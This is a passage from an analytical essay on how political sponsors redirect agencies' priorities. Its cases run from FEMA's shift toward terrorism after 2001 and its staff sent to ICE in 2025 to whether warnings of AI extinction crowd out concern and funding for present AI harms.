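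Birkland argues that this happened after 2001, when federal law enforcement officials, military officers and private contractors took precedence over the state and local officials who had managed disasters. The government assumed the newcomers could deal with terrorism, but nobody had tested that belief.

Emergency managers already knew how to do much of the work that follows a bombing, though, because it is the same as after any other disaster. For outsiders to take over, people had to believe that this experience was no longer relevant. Tierney called this belief the "9-12 syndrome". She links it to a preoccupation with terrorism as the only significant physical threat, and to a military style of command that favoured secrecy over openness.

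Her best example is the national emergency plan. The United States already had a Federal Response Plan, which practitioners had tested in many disasters and had served the country after the attacks. Officials decided to write a new plan instead of improving the old one. If they had judged the old plan by its results, they would have needed to identify a failure serious enough to justify replacing it.

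The syndrome is a critic's diagnosis, however, and Tierney did not measure how many officials held the belief. Some may simply have wanted control and found the belief a convenient argument. State and local agencies also resisted, and in 2003 they forced the White House to drop its first draft of a "new paradigm". Rubin and Renda-Tanali, who had charted the aftermath of major American disasters since 1965, at first thought that September 2001 broke the pattern. They later decided that its aftermath still fitted the usual sequence of official reports, new laws, new plans and reorganisations.

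The finding that interest groups changed little after the attacks can be reconciled with Birkland and Tierney, although the two seem to conflict. Birkland and Tierney were writing mainly about emergency management, and one policy area can change greatly while change across eight is limited. An association of emergency managers can also keep appearing at hearings while its members lose influence over federal plans. Birkland and Tierney are more convincing about who ran the new programmes than about who took part in policymaking generally.

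### Were officials learning from the attacks?

Birkland writes that the attacks added little information about the risk of terrorism, which specialists had been discussing for years. He rejects most of the argument that the government had underestimated terrorism and was right to shift. But he grants that one can argue attention had been "too low" before the attacks, particularly among the public.

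Both points can be right, because people learn different amounts from the same event, depending on what they already believed. An official might think there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk of an attack on this scale is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. The official's overall estimate is then 1.9 per cent. After one attack, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher figure is correct rises to 53 per cent and the overall estimate to 5.7 per cent, three times as high. A specialist who had considered the two figures equally likely would go from 5.5 to 9.2 per cent, an increase of only two-thirds.

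On these invented numbers, an official who had paid little attention to terrorism should have changed priorities substantially. The effect should also fade slowly, since five years without another attack would lower the first official's estimate only to 4.7 per cent. Terrorism grants grew far more than threefold, but that does not prove an overreaction. If earlier spending was much too low for the risk, a large increase could be right even for an official whose estimate had not changed.

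Birkland also says that concern about catastrophic terrorism distorts federal decisions out of proportion to the risk. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the risk of terrorism is not yet well understood. He also suggests that new technology and a shift towards mass-casualty attacks may have made catastrophic terrorism more feasible. His case is stronger for a particular town, because it is often fairly certain that the town will flood long before it is attacked.

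He is more persuasive about the remedy. He argues that the attacks exposed failures in intelligence, national security planning and immigration control, but that emergency workers at the Pentagon and in New York performed reasonably well under terrible conditions. The government nevertheless moved FEMA into a new department and left out the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency, which had the most influence over preventing an attack. Nothing in the evidence from that day required FEMA to move. Most reform proposals from before the attacks already favoured more centralised direction of policy, so this part of the response looks more like an old proposal adopted when the opportunity arose than a lesson learned from the attacks.

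Other parts of the shift do look like learning. New York's police and fire departments had long worked without a shared command, communications failed, and the city lost its new emergency centre because it was in the World Trade Center complex. The Coast Guard captain said FEMA took five or six days to set up its regional operations centres. Grants for radios that let different agencies talk to one another addressed a weakness the attacks had exposed.

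## How much depends on who sponsors a threat?

People with power over an agency can redirect its staff and rewrite its rules without a new disaster, but they have found it harder to raise large sums for preparedness before the public is alarmed. Public attention and political sponsorship rose together after September 2001, so cases where a threat had one without the other are more informative.

Attention may make officials want to act, but only people with formal authority can change what an agency does. A president can create an office and choose its head. Witt, for example, turned FEMA towards natural disasters in 1993, a year before Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act. A president can also leave a post unfilled. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that FEMA had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Congress can write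 a purpose into a grant, which then binds local buyers until Congress changes the law. Its rule reserving part of the terrorism grants for police work has remained in force after most of the money was gone.

### The terrorism office of May 2001

On 8 May 2001, four months before the September 11 attacks, President Bush asked FEMA's director, Joe Allbaugh, to create an Office of National Preparedness. The Defense, Justice, Energy and health departments and other agencies ran separate federal programmes for dealing with the consequences of a nuclear, chemical or biological attack, and the new office was to coordinate them all. Vice President Dick Cheney would oversee the wider effort. Bush's *Statement on Domestic Preparedness Against Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) described the threat as "not immediate" but "very real".

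No new attack had prompted this, and attacks on Americans were declining at the time, according to OODA Loop's news brief *Washington worries about terrorism*. But specialists and legislators were already interested. A U.S. House of Representatives report from the 1999–2000 Congress concerned a bill to strengthen planning by FEMA and other agencies for terrorist attacks. FEMA had also worked with five other agencies in February 2001 on a joint plan for responding to a terrorist attack, according to Government Executive's *Bush creates new office to fight domestic terrorism* (2001).

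The office was not meant to replace preparation for natural disasters. News On 6 (2001) reported that Bush wanted FEMA, which normally dealt with floods and tornadoes, to tackle terrorism "as well". In a speech the same day, FEMA called for any special preparation these weapons required to be built on existing all-hazards plans.

Presidential backing created an office for terrorism but did not bring much money, since the large grants to first responders came only after the attacks. The office did not last, because Congress soon gave its duties to ODP. Its main legacy may have been Bush's later proposal to put FEMA in charge of all terrorism preparedness, which extended his existing plan.

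### A minimum grant for every state

In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act guaranteed each state at least 0.75 per cent of the federal money for state and local terrorism preparedness. The fifty states' minimum shares added up to 37.5 per cent, and shares for the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and smaller territories brought the total to about 40 per cent. This money was allocated regardless of where an attack was likely. The state grant programme had $1.1 billion in fiscal 2005, so each state's minimum was $8.25 million, or about $16 per resident in Wyoming and 23 cents per resident in California.

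The formula gave every member of Congress a local reason to support terrorism grants, including members whose states terrorists were unlikely to attack. Members defended it firmly in the fiscal 2005 budget, when the Bush administration wanted to distribute the money by population concentration, critical infrastructure and other signs of risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2005 Appropriations for First Responder Preparedness* (2006) gives the amounts at each stage, in millions of dollars. Its figures for urban grants include some money for ports and public transport.

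| | State grants | Urban grants |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2004 | 1,700 | 725 |
| Administration's request for 2005 | 700 | 1,446 |
| House | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Senate | 940 | 1,200 |
| Final 2005 amount | 1,100 | 1,200 |

Congress kept the minimum and gave the state grants $400 million more than the administration had requested, and the cities $246 million less. Still, it favoured the cities much more than it had in 2004. The Senate, where small states have the most influence, proposed less for the state grants than the House did, so small-state senators cannot fully explain Congress's choices.

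Wide support for the grants hurt work on terrorism. After Katrina, the Heritage Foundation complained that the grant formula was turning homeland security into state entitlements, and that Washington had handed out money with little regard for national priorities. Preparation for frequent hazards may have benefited. The Congressional Research Service noted that many states also relied on the grants to prepare for natural hazards, and a rural state with little fear of an attack had good reason to buy equipment it could use in a flood.

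Nobody can tell how Congress would have voted without the minimum, since the attacks alone might have produced a large majority for the grants. The formula also didn't protect total grant funding, which later shrank even though every state still had a stake in it.

### Which interest groups mobilised

Officials seem to have chosen which interest groups to involve more than groups forced their way in, which is how May and colleagues explained the lack of upheaval among these groups after the attacks. They also found little sign that involvement in one policy area spilled over into another. If their explanation is right, a group's influence depended partly on whether someone in power wanted its help.

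The experience of state emergency managers fits this. In 1976 civil defence directors objected to the rule limiting federal money to nuclear preparedness, and Congress took their side within months. In 2005 the National Emergency Management Association objected just as strongly to the neglect of natural hazards, but DHS went ahead with its reorganisation. The two groups had similar members and complaints, but the first had a sponsor in Congress when it objected. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second group, because Katrina struck only weeks after its last warnings, and Congress then adopted much of what emergency managers wanted.

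### Do voters reward preparedness?

Politicians have less reason to sponsor preparedness if voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes from the 3,141 counties of the United States, leaving out Alaska for lack of county results. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and estimated:

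president's party's vote share = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × its previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Relief and preparedness are each measured as the logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person in the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes nationwide changes, such as those in the economy, so the estimates come from changes within counties.

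In Healy and Malhotra's fuller model, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gains the president's party about 0.77 percentage points. The coefficient for relief is 0.454, and the increase multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by 5.5, so the gain is 0.454 × ln 5.5. They estimate that one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief.

The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so the study found no reward. It also rules out a large one, because even at the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the same increase in preparedness spending would gain the party only about 0.12 points.

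Yet preparedness seemed to be a bargain. Each dollar spent on it was followed by about $7.37 less disaster damage over the next four-year cycle, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra estimated the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. They caution that these figures are averages, so the next project might be worth less than those the government had already chosen.

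Voters may have rewarded direct payments rather than relief in general. Payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but relief that served a whole community, such as debris removal, did not. Most preparedness spending also goes to communities, so a levee, like debris removal, may bring a president few votes.

The study also appears to show that terrorism displaced spending on natural disasters, but this may be partly or wholly an accident of record-keeping. Excluding grants to firefighters, federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to the shift towards terrorism. Their list of programmes includes DHS's new codes for several grants that moved to the department in 2003, but no new code for Emergency Management Performance Grants.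 Those grants came to $345 million in fiscal 2003 and 2004, or about $1.19 per person. If they dropped out of the count when their code changed, adding them back would erase the fall. The finding about voters is more secure, because it held when Healy and Malhotra left out each election in turn.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged the idea that voters do not care about preparedness. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention, including preparedness, over relief, while 20 per cent preferred relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

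They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor seeking re-election. The governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

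People can easily sound prudent in a survey, so the researchers also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them at general elections. That is 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for legislature-referred measures in general, but with only eleven measures, one different result would have changed the 82 per cent figure by nine points.

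These findings and the county results can both be true. The survey told people exactly what the governor had done, while most real voters never learn who paid for a stronger dam. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that also suggests information matters. The research found that people opposed the spending because they misunderstood the benefits of preparedness, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters.

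Politicians may also be misinformed. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this will not sponsor preparedness even where it would win votes. Neither study shows whether voters reward preparation for terrorism, which they may notice more because they fear attacks more.

### FEMA and immigration enforcement

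President Trump ordered a rapid expansion of immigration enforcement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, and DHS drew on FEMA's staff, grant programmes and influence over the states.

The best evidence about staff comes from FEMA's written answers to the GAO, quoted in *Stretched Thin* (2026), a report by House Transportation Committee Democrats. The Democrats opposed the policy, and much of their other evidence comes from anonymous witnesses, but here FEMA was describing its own actions. FEMA said that 125 employees from its security and personnel offices went to work for ICE from August 2025, helping to hire and vet new officers. Another 41 volunteered for the Department of Homeland Security's border and enforcement mission, and 25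 of them were still deployed when FEMA replied. The volunteers' duties included logistics for moving detainees and helping to plan "arrests, raids, and patrols".

A DHS spokeswoman said the reassignments would last 90 days and would not disrupt FEMA's critical operations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump admin shifts disaster agency staff to ICE during hurricane season* (2025). They lasted longer. FEMA told the GAO that the employees began to return only in January 2026 and that it had extended some assignments until May.

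Sending employees to immigration work clearly diverted staff time, but it explains little of FEMA's decline. The House Democrats say the agency has lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 through cuts, departures and reassignments, about 30 times the number FEMA told the GAO it had sent to immigration work. A hiring freeze until May 2026 stopped FEMA from replacing them. The administration's wish for a smaller workforce therefore did more damage than its immigration policy.

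The reassignments did fall heavily on a few offices. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS reassigns more than 100 FEMA employees to ICE* (2025), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that they took half of FEMA's personnel department. A former employee told the House investigators that work for ICE used up nearly all of FEMA's capacity to hire and to manage staff records. This probably delayed routine changes, but FEMA had few recruits of its own to process because of the freeze.

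FEMA said the pay and benefits of the staff it lent to ICE came to $1.33 million up to February 2026. Divided among 125 people, that is less than $11,000 each, which is too little for several months of federal pay, so the figure probably leaves out some of the staff.

In September 2025 DHS announced a much larger sum, $608.4 million, for Florida under a new grant programme for detaining immigrants. FEMA had paid about $59 million of it by May 2026. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said the money for one Florida detention centre would come largely from FEMA's Shelter and Services Program, which Congress had created to help pay for migrants' food and shelter. If so, the centre took money from services for migrants rather than from flood preparation.

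Earlier administrations had also used FEMA at the border, in 2014, in 2019 and from 2021 to 2024. FEMA's incident management teams spent 502 deployment days on missions outside disaster law between 2014 and 2021, and the agency warned that such work reduced its readiness. Those missions were mostly humanitarian, such as caring for children who had arrived alone, whereas planning arrests was new.

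The clauses that protect FEMA from the rest of DHS make an exception for assignments that do not reduce the agency's ability to do its job. Democrats on the House Transportation Committee say DHS broke the law, while DHS's assurance about critical operations amounts to a claim that the exception applied. The clauses did not stop DHS from moving the staff.

Courts have been a stronger check on grant conditions. In September 2025 Judge William Smith blocked requirements that would in effect have withheld disaster aid from states that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A month later he rebuked the government for ignoring the order (Uebelacker, *Trump continues to flout court orders by tying FEMA funding*, 2026). In July 2026, 25 states sued over another attempt to use preparedness and security grants to change their policies on elections and immigration (CBS News, *25 states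 sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding*, 2026). By October the states said nearly $1 billion for counterterrorism and emergency management was at stake.

On 9 November 2026 the federal court in Rhode Island enforced its earlier judgment against a nearly identical set of immigration conditions for fiscal 2026, according to *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. California was one of the states that brought the case. Separately from those conditions, the fiscal 2026 grant notice makes immigration enforcement one of its spending priorities.

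### Planning for a no-deal Brexit

In Britain, preparing for a political deadline displaced some pandemic planning. Before the United Kingdom left the European Union in January 2020, its government ran Operation Yellowhammer, a programme to prepare for the disruption that leaving without an agreement might cause. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that this programme took people away from pandemic planning and that officials paused some of that planning as a result. Many of the improvements they had agreed on after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, were unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

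Some of the no-deal work was also useful in the pandemic. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that what his department had learned about medicine supplies while preparing for no deal kept hospitals from running out of intensive care drugs. He was defending his own record, but both emergencies plainly required securing drug supplies.

It is also unclear how much the paused work would have helped. The inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners assumed influenza and gave too little thought to stopping a new virus from spreading. Finishing those plans would not have corrected that mistake. More generally, the inquiry criticized a system under such constant strain that it could prepare for one emergency only by stopping work on another. The FBI had the same difficulty after 2001, when its leaders gave it a new priority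 but few additional agents.

### Do sponsors only follow public attention?

A sceptic could argue that sponsorship explains nothing by itself, because politicians back whatever the public already worries about. If so, public attention to a threat should rise before politicians sponsor it, and they should turn to whichever threat most recently alarmed people.

| Case | Public attention | What sponsors did |
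|---|---|---|
| FEMA's terrorism office | No new attack | Bush created it in May 2001 |
| Large terrorism grants | Attacks in September 2001 | Congress voted most of the increase for fiscal 2003 |
| Smallpox campaign | Anthrax letters in autumn 2001 | Bush announced it in December 2002 |
| No-deal planning | Brexit dominated politics | Ministers expanded it as the deadline approached |
| FEMA staff sent to ICE | Texas floods in July 2025 | DHS moved the staff in August 2025 |

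The sceptic is right about the large terrorism grants, which followed the attacks. The no-deal case is weak evidence either way, because ministers and the public were preoccupied with Brexit at the same time. Attention to bioterrorism also preceded the smallpox campaign, but the anthrax letters did not point to smallpox. Officials chose that disease without evidence of an imminent attack.

FEMA's staff transfers are the hardest case for the sceptic to explain. A month after the Texas floods killed more than 100 people, and during hurricane season, DHS moved staff out of FEMA because it wanted to recruit 10,000 ICE officers. If officials simply followed the latest disaster, they should have moved staff into FEMA.

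Immigration had been central to the 2024 election, so the administration was partly following an older and broader public concern. But almost any issue a president cares about has had public attention at some time. Several years of attention may explain why immigration was a priority, but not why DHS took the staff from FEMA in the middle of the hurricane season.

Sponsors have also failed without public support. President Reagan endorsed civil defence, for example, but it never received the budget that FEMA had planned. A president can reassign existing staff with an order, but a large new programme needs Congress to vote money every year, which is much easier when voters are frightened.

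## Does talk of AI extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

Talk of AI extinction does not seem to make people worry less about the harms AI already causes. There is much less evidence on whether it draws money, researchers or officials' time away from work on those harms. Steady public concern would not rule that out, because political sponsors can move staff and money even when voters' fears stay the same.

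### What the critics claimed

The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says regulators should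 focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it, which made some critics more suspicious. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The journal *Nature* took the critics' side in a June editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Price (2024), quotes the editorial's argument that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment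 and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Critics developed the argument over the next two years. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft among AI's real harms, and accused company laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complained in *Artificial Power* of a misplaced focus on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". Müller and Spielkamp concentrated on money and political influence in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

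These texts contain four separate claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs.
- **Money and talent:** funders and researchers choose work on extinction over work on present harms.
- **Regulation:** officials spend their time on speculative dangers and leave existing abuses alone.
- **Benefit to companies:** the warnings make AI look powerful, which attracts investment and helps companies avoid responsibility for what they do now.

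Talk of AI extinction could draw funding away from present harms, make the public worry less about them, or benefit AI companies, and any of these could happen without the others. A foundation could move its grants to extinction research while the public worried about jobs as much as ever, and a company could profit from sounding dangerous even if nobody neglected present harms as a result.

### Three experiments on 10,800 people

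In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI extinction reduces public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

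Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, but their test of the crowding-out claim relies on three:

- capability, meaning how likely people thought AI was to cause a harm or become able to cause it;
- likelihood, meaning how probable they thought the harm was within ten years;
- impact, meaning how significant they thought it would be if it happened.

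The table shows the effect of reading about extinction. The P values are adjusted because, with 69 hypotheses, a few would look significant by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
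| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more convinced that AI could cause it. The last seven effects would be negative if such reading also crowded out concern about immediate harms, but six are positive. Only one of those six is statistically significant, so the experiments are better evidence that this concern did not fall than that it rose.

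The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which just missed statistical significance. A critic who had seen only that study could fairly have cited the drop. Study 3 repeated the test with more people, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category, and found a slight rise. Its published P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. If the two studies are given equal weight, the average is still a drop of about 0.16 points, but that is very little on a ten-point scale.

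Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be vastly worse than biased hiring. Perhaps they used the scale to show that they considered an outcome serious, without comparing how many people it would affect.

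### What the experiments could not measure

Participants read five headlines and answered a survey. Years of news coverage might affect them differently. Hoes and Gilardi recruited the volunteers through a commercial website, and the sample was balanced for ideology and gender but was not drawn at random from the public.

Using a control group that read nothing also makes the study less likely to detect crowding out. People who read about extinction are already thinking about AI's dangers, while people who read nothing may not be. Critics have a different situation in mind, in which a newspaper may run a story about extinction in place of one about wrongful arrests. A closer test would compare readers of the extinction headlines with readers of the immediate-harm headlines.

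Participants also did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk, so someone could rate both nine out of ten and afterwards talk only about extinction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people talked less about climate change but worried about it as much as before, and a survey like this would miss a similar change for AI. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

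The experiments' most important limitation is that their participants did not control budgets or rules. Public concern can hold steady while a foundation changes its grants or a ministry reassigns its staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they do not settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

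Extinction may worry people too little to crowd out their concern about everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They think extinction messages have failed to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily connect the danger to their own lives. If so, an agenda that followed public feeling would be more likely to neglect extinction than present harms, as the dilution claim predicts.

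### American opinion in 2026

Americans became more worried about AI after the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the extinction warnings of 2023. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It has hardly changed since, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. The timing does not show how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much to the technology, and respondents to this question do not say what concerns them.

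Polls suggest that fear of extinction and fear of everyday harms from AI are both common. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with randomly recruited participants and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*).

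Other polls found majorities for action on AI or against its expansion:

- 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*;
- 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026);
- most opposed building more data centres, in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

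The 73 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll does not mean that extinction is most Americans' main worry about AI, because the question named that danger and did not ask people to rank it against others. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated several harms and considered extinction less likely than the immediate ones.

These polls make it hard to believe that talk of extinction has displaced everyday worries about AI on a large scale. They cannot rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many people would worry about jobs or privacy if the warnings of 2023 had never appeared.

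### Attention and grants after the warnings of 2023

AI extinction suddenly became a major news subject in spring 2023, so changes in attention to other AI concerns soon afterwards offer an early test of the crowding-out claim. Google searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the extinction warnings. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by half a standard deviation, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by about as much. On Twitter, prominent critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers at least as quickly as before.

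Much of this may only show that everything to do with AI was attracting interest. A statistical model of searches since January 2022 tried to correct for that by holding general interest in AI constant. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction then went with these changes in other searches:

| Search topic | Change (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
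| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Searches for most of the other critics and organisations in the model showed no clear change. The drop in searches for copyright is the best sign of crowding out here, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The model also assumes that no hidden influence affected both kinds of search. If a dispute brought Bender and extinction into the news in the same week, for example, interest in one would appear to cause interest in the other.

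Funding for some well-known critics grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

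This is good evidence that funding for those two groups was not cut in absolute terms in 2023, but weak evidence about smaller organisations. Foundations can also take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these grants before talk of AI extinction became prominent.

It is easier to believe that present harms now get a smaller share of attention. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder rooted in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They add that OpenAI has funded research on controlling superhuman AI since 2023, and that the British government announced an international fund for similar work in 2025.

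Whether this counts as displacement depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy's donors may have funded AI safety because they feared a catastrophe, and might otherwise have chosen global health or pandemics over algorithmic bias. NIAID made much the same argument about biodefence money after 2001, supported by budget figures for other institutes. A similar comparison for AI would need to follow both kinds of funding over several years, including at foundations that were never interested in extinction. Critics have a stronger case on government money, since a ministry that pays for research on superhuman AI could also pay for audits of the systems that employers and police already use.

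There is even less evidence that talk of extinction draws talent away from work on present harms. Price mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article that described elite universities as "fixated on the AI apocalypse", but a student who joins an AI safety group may otherwise have worked for an AI company rather than a civil rights organisation.

### Did officials and companies respond as critics feared?

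Warnings of extinction did reach officials. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue* (2026) that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning. The European Commission later chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for such warnings, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. Müller and Spielkamp report that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who the following year became one of four senators leading the Senate's discussions of AI policy.

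This is evidence of access, but showing displacement would require an example such as a bill on present harms that the senators dropped or a European rule that officials never wrote. Britain's House of Lords also resisted talk of extinction, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

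One prominent critic has abandoned the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-writes the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in response to the 2023 pause letter. When Hoes and Gilardi's results appeared, he said that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed the argument held for public opinion or for the coalitions that influence policy. Since President Biden's executive order of October 2023, he said, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Narayanan had no obvious motive for conceding the point, although other critics may judge the same events differently.

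The claim about companies is partly about motives. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are building the systems they warn about. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that extinction warnings also advertise AI as all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to whether development should go faster or slower. Müller and Spielkamp think the risk of extinction suits investors because it costs them nothing in the near term. In their view, either AI stays under control and companies keep their profits, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter.

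That last argument does not account for what many people who issue the warnings want governments to do. The 2023 letter's signatories asked for a pause, which would have immediately cost the leading companies money. Price points out that commercial motives also cannot explain why academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley share the concern.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms into causal steps and finds each doubtful. ChatGPT, rather than the warnings, may have attracted the surge of investment, and the rapid development that followed may have prompted the warnings. More investment would not necessarily distract people from present harms either. The paper concedes that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those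 harms, though they can do so without mentioning extinction.

### When one risk outranks every other

Müller and Spielkamp have a better reply to the experiments, one that does not depend on public opinion. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other. But they think this no longer holds once decision-makers adopt longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

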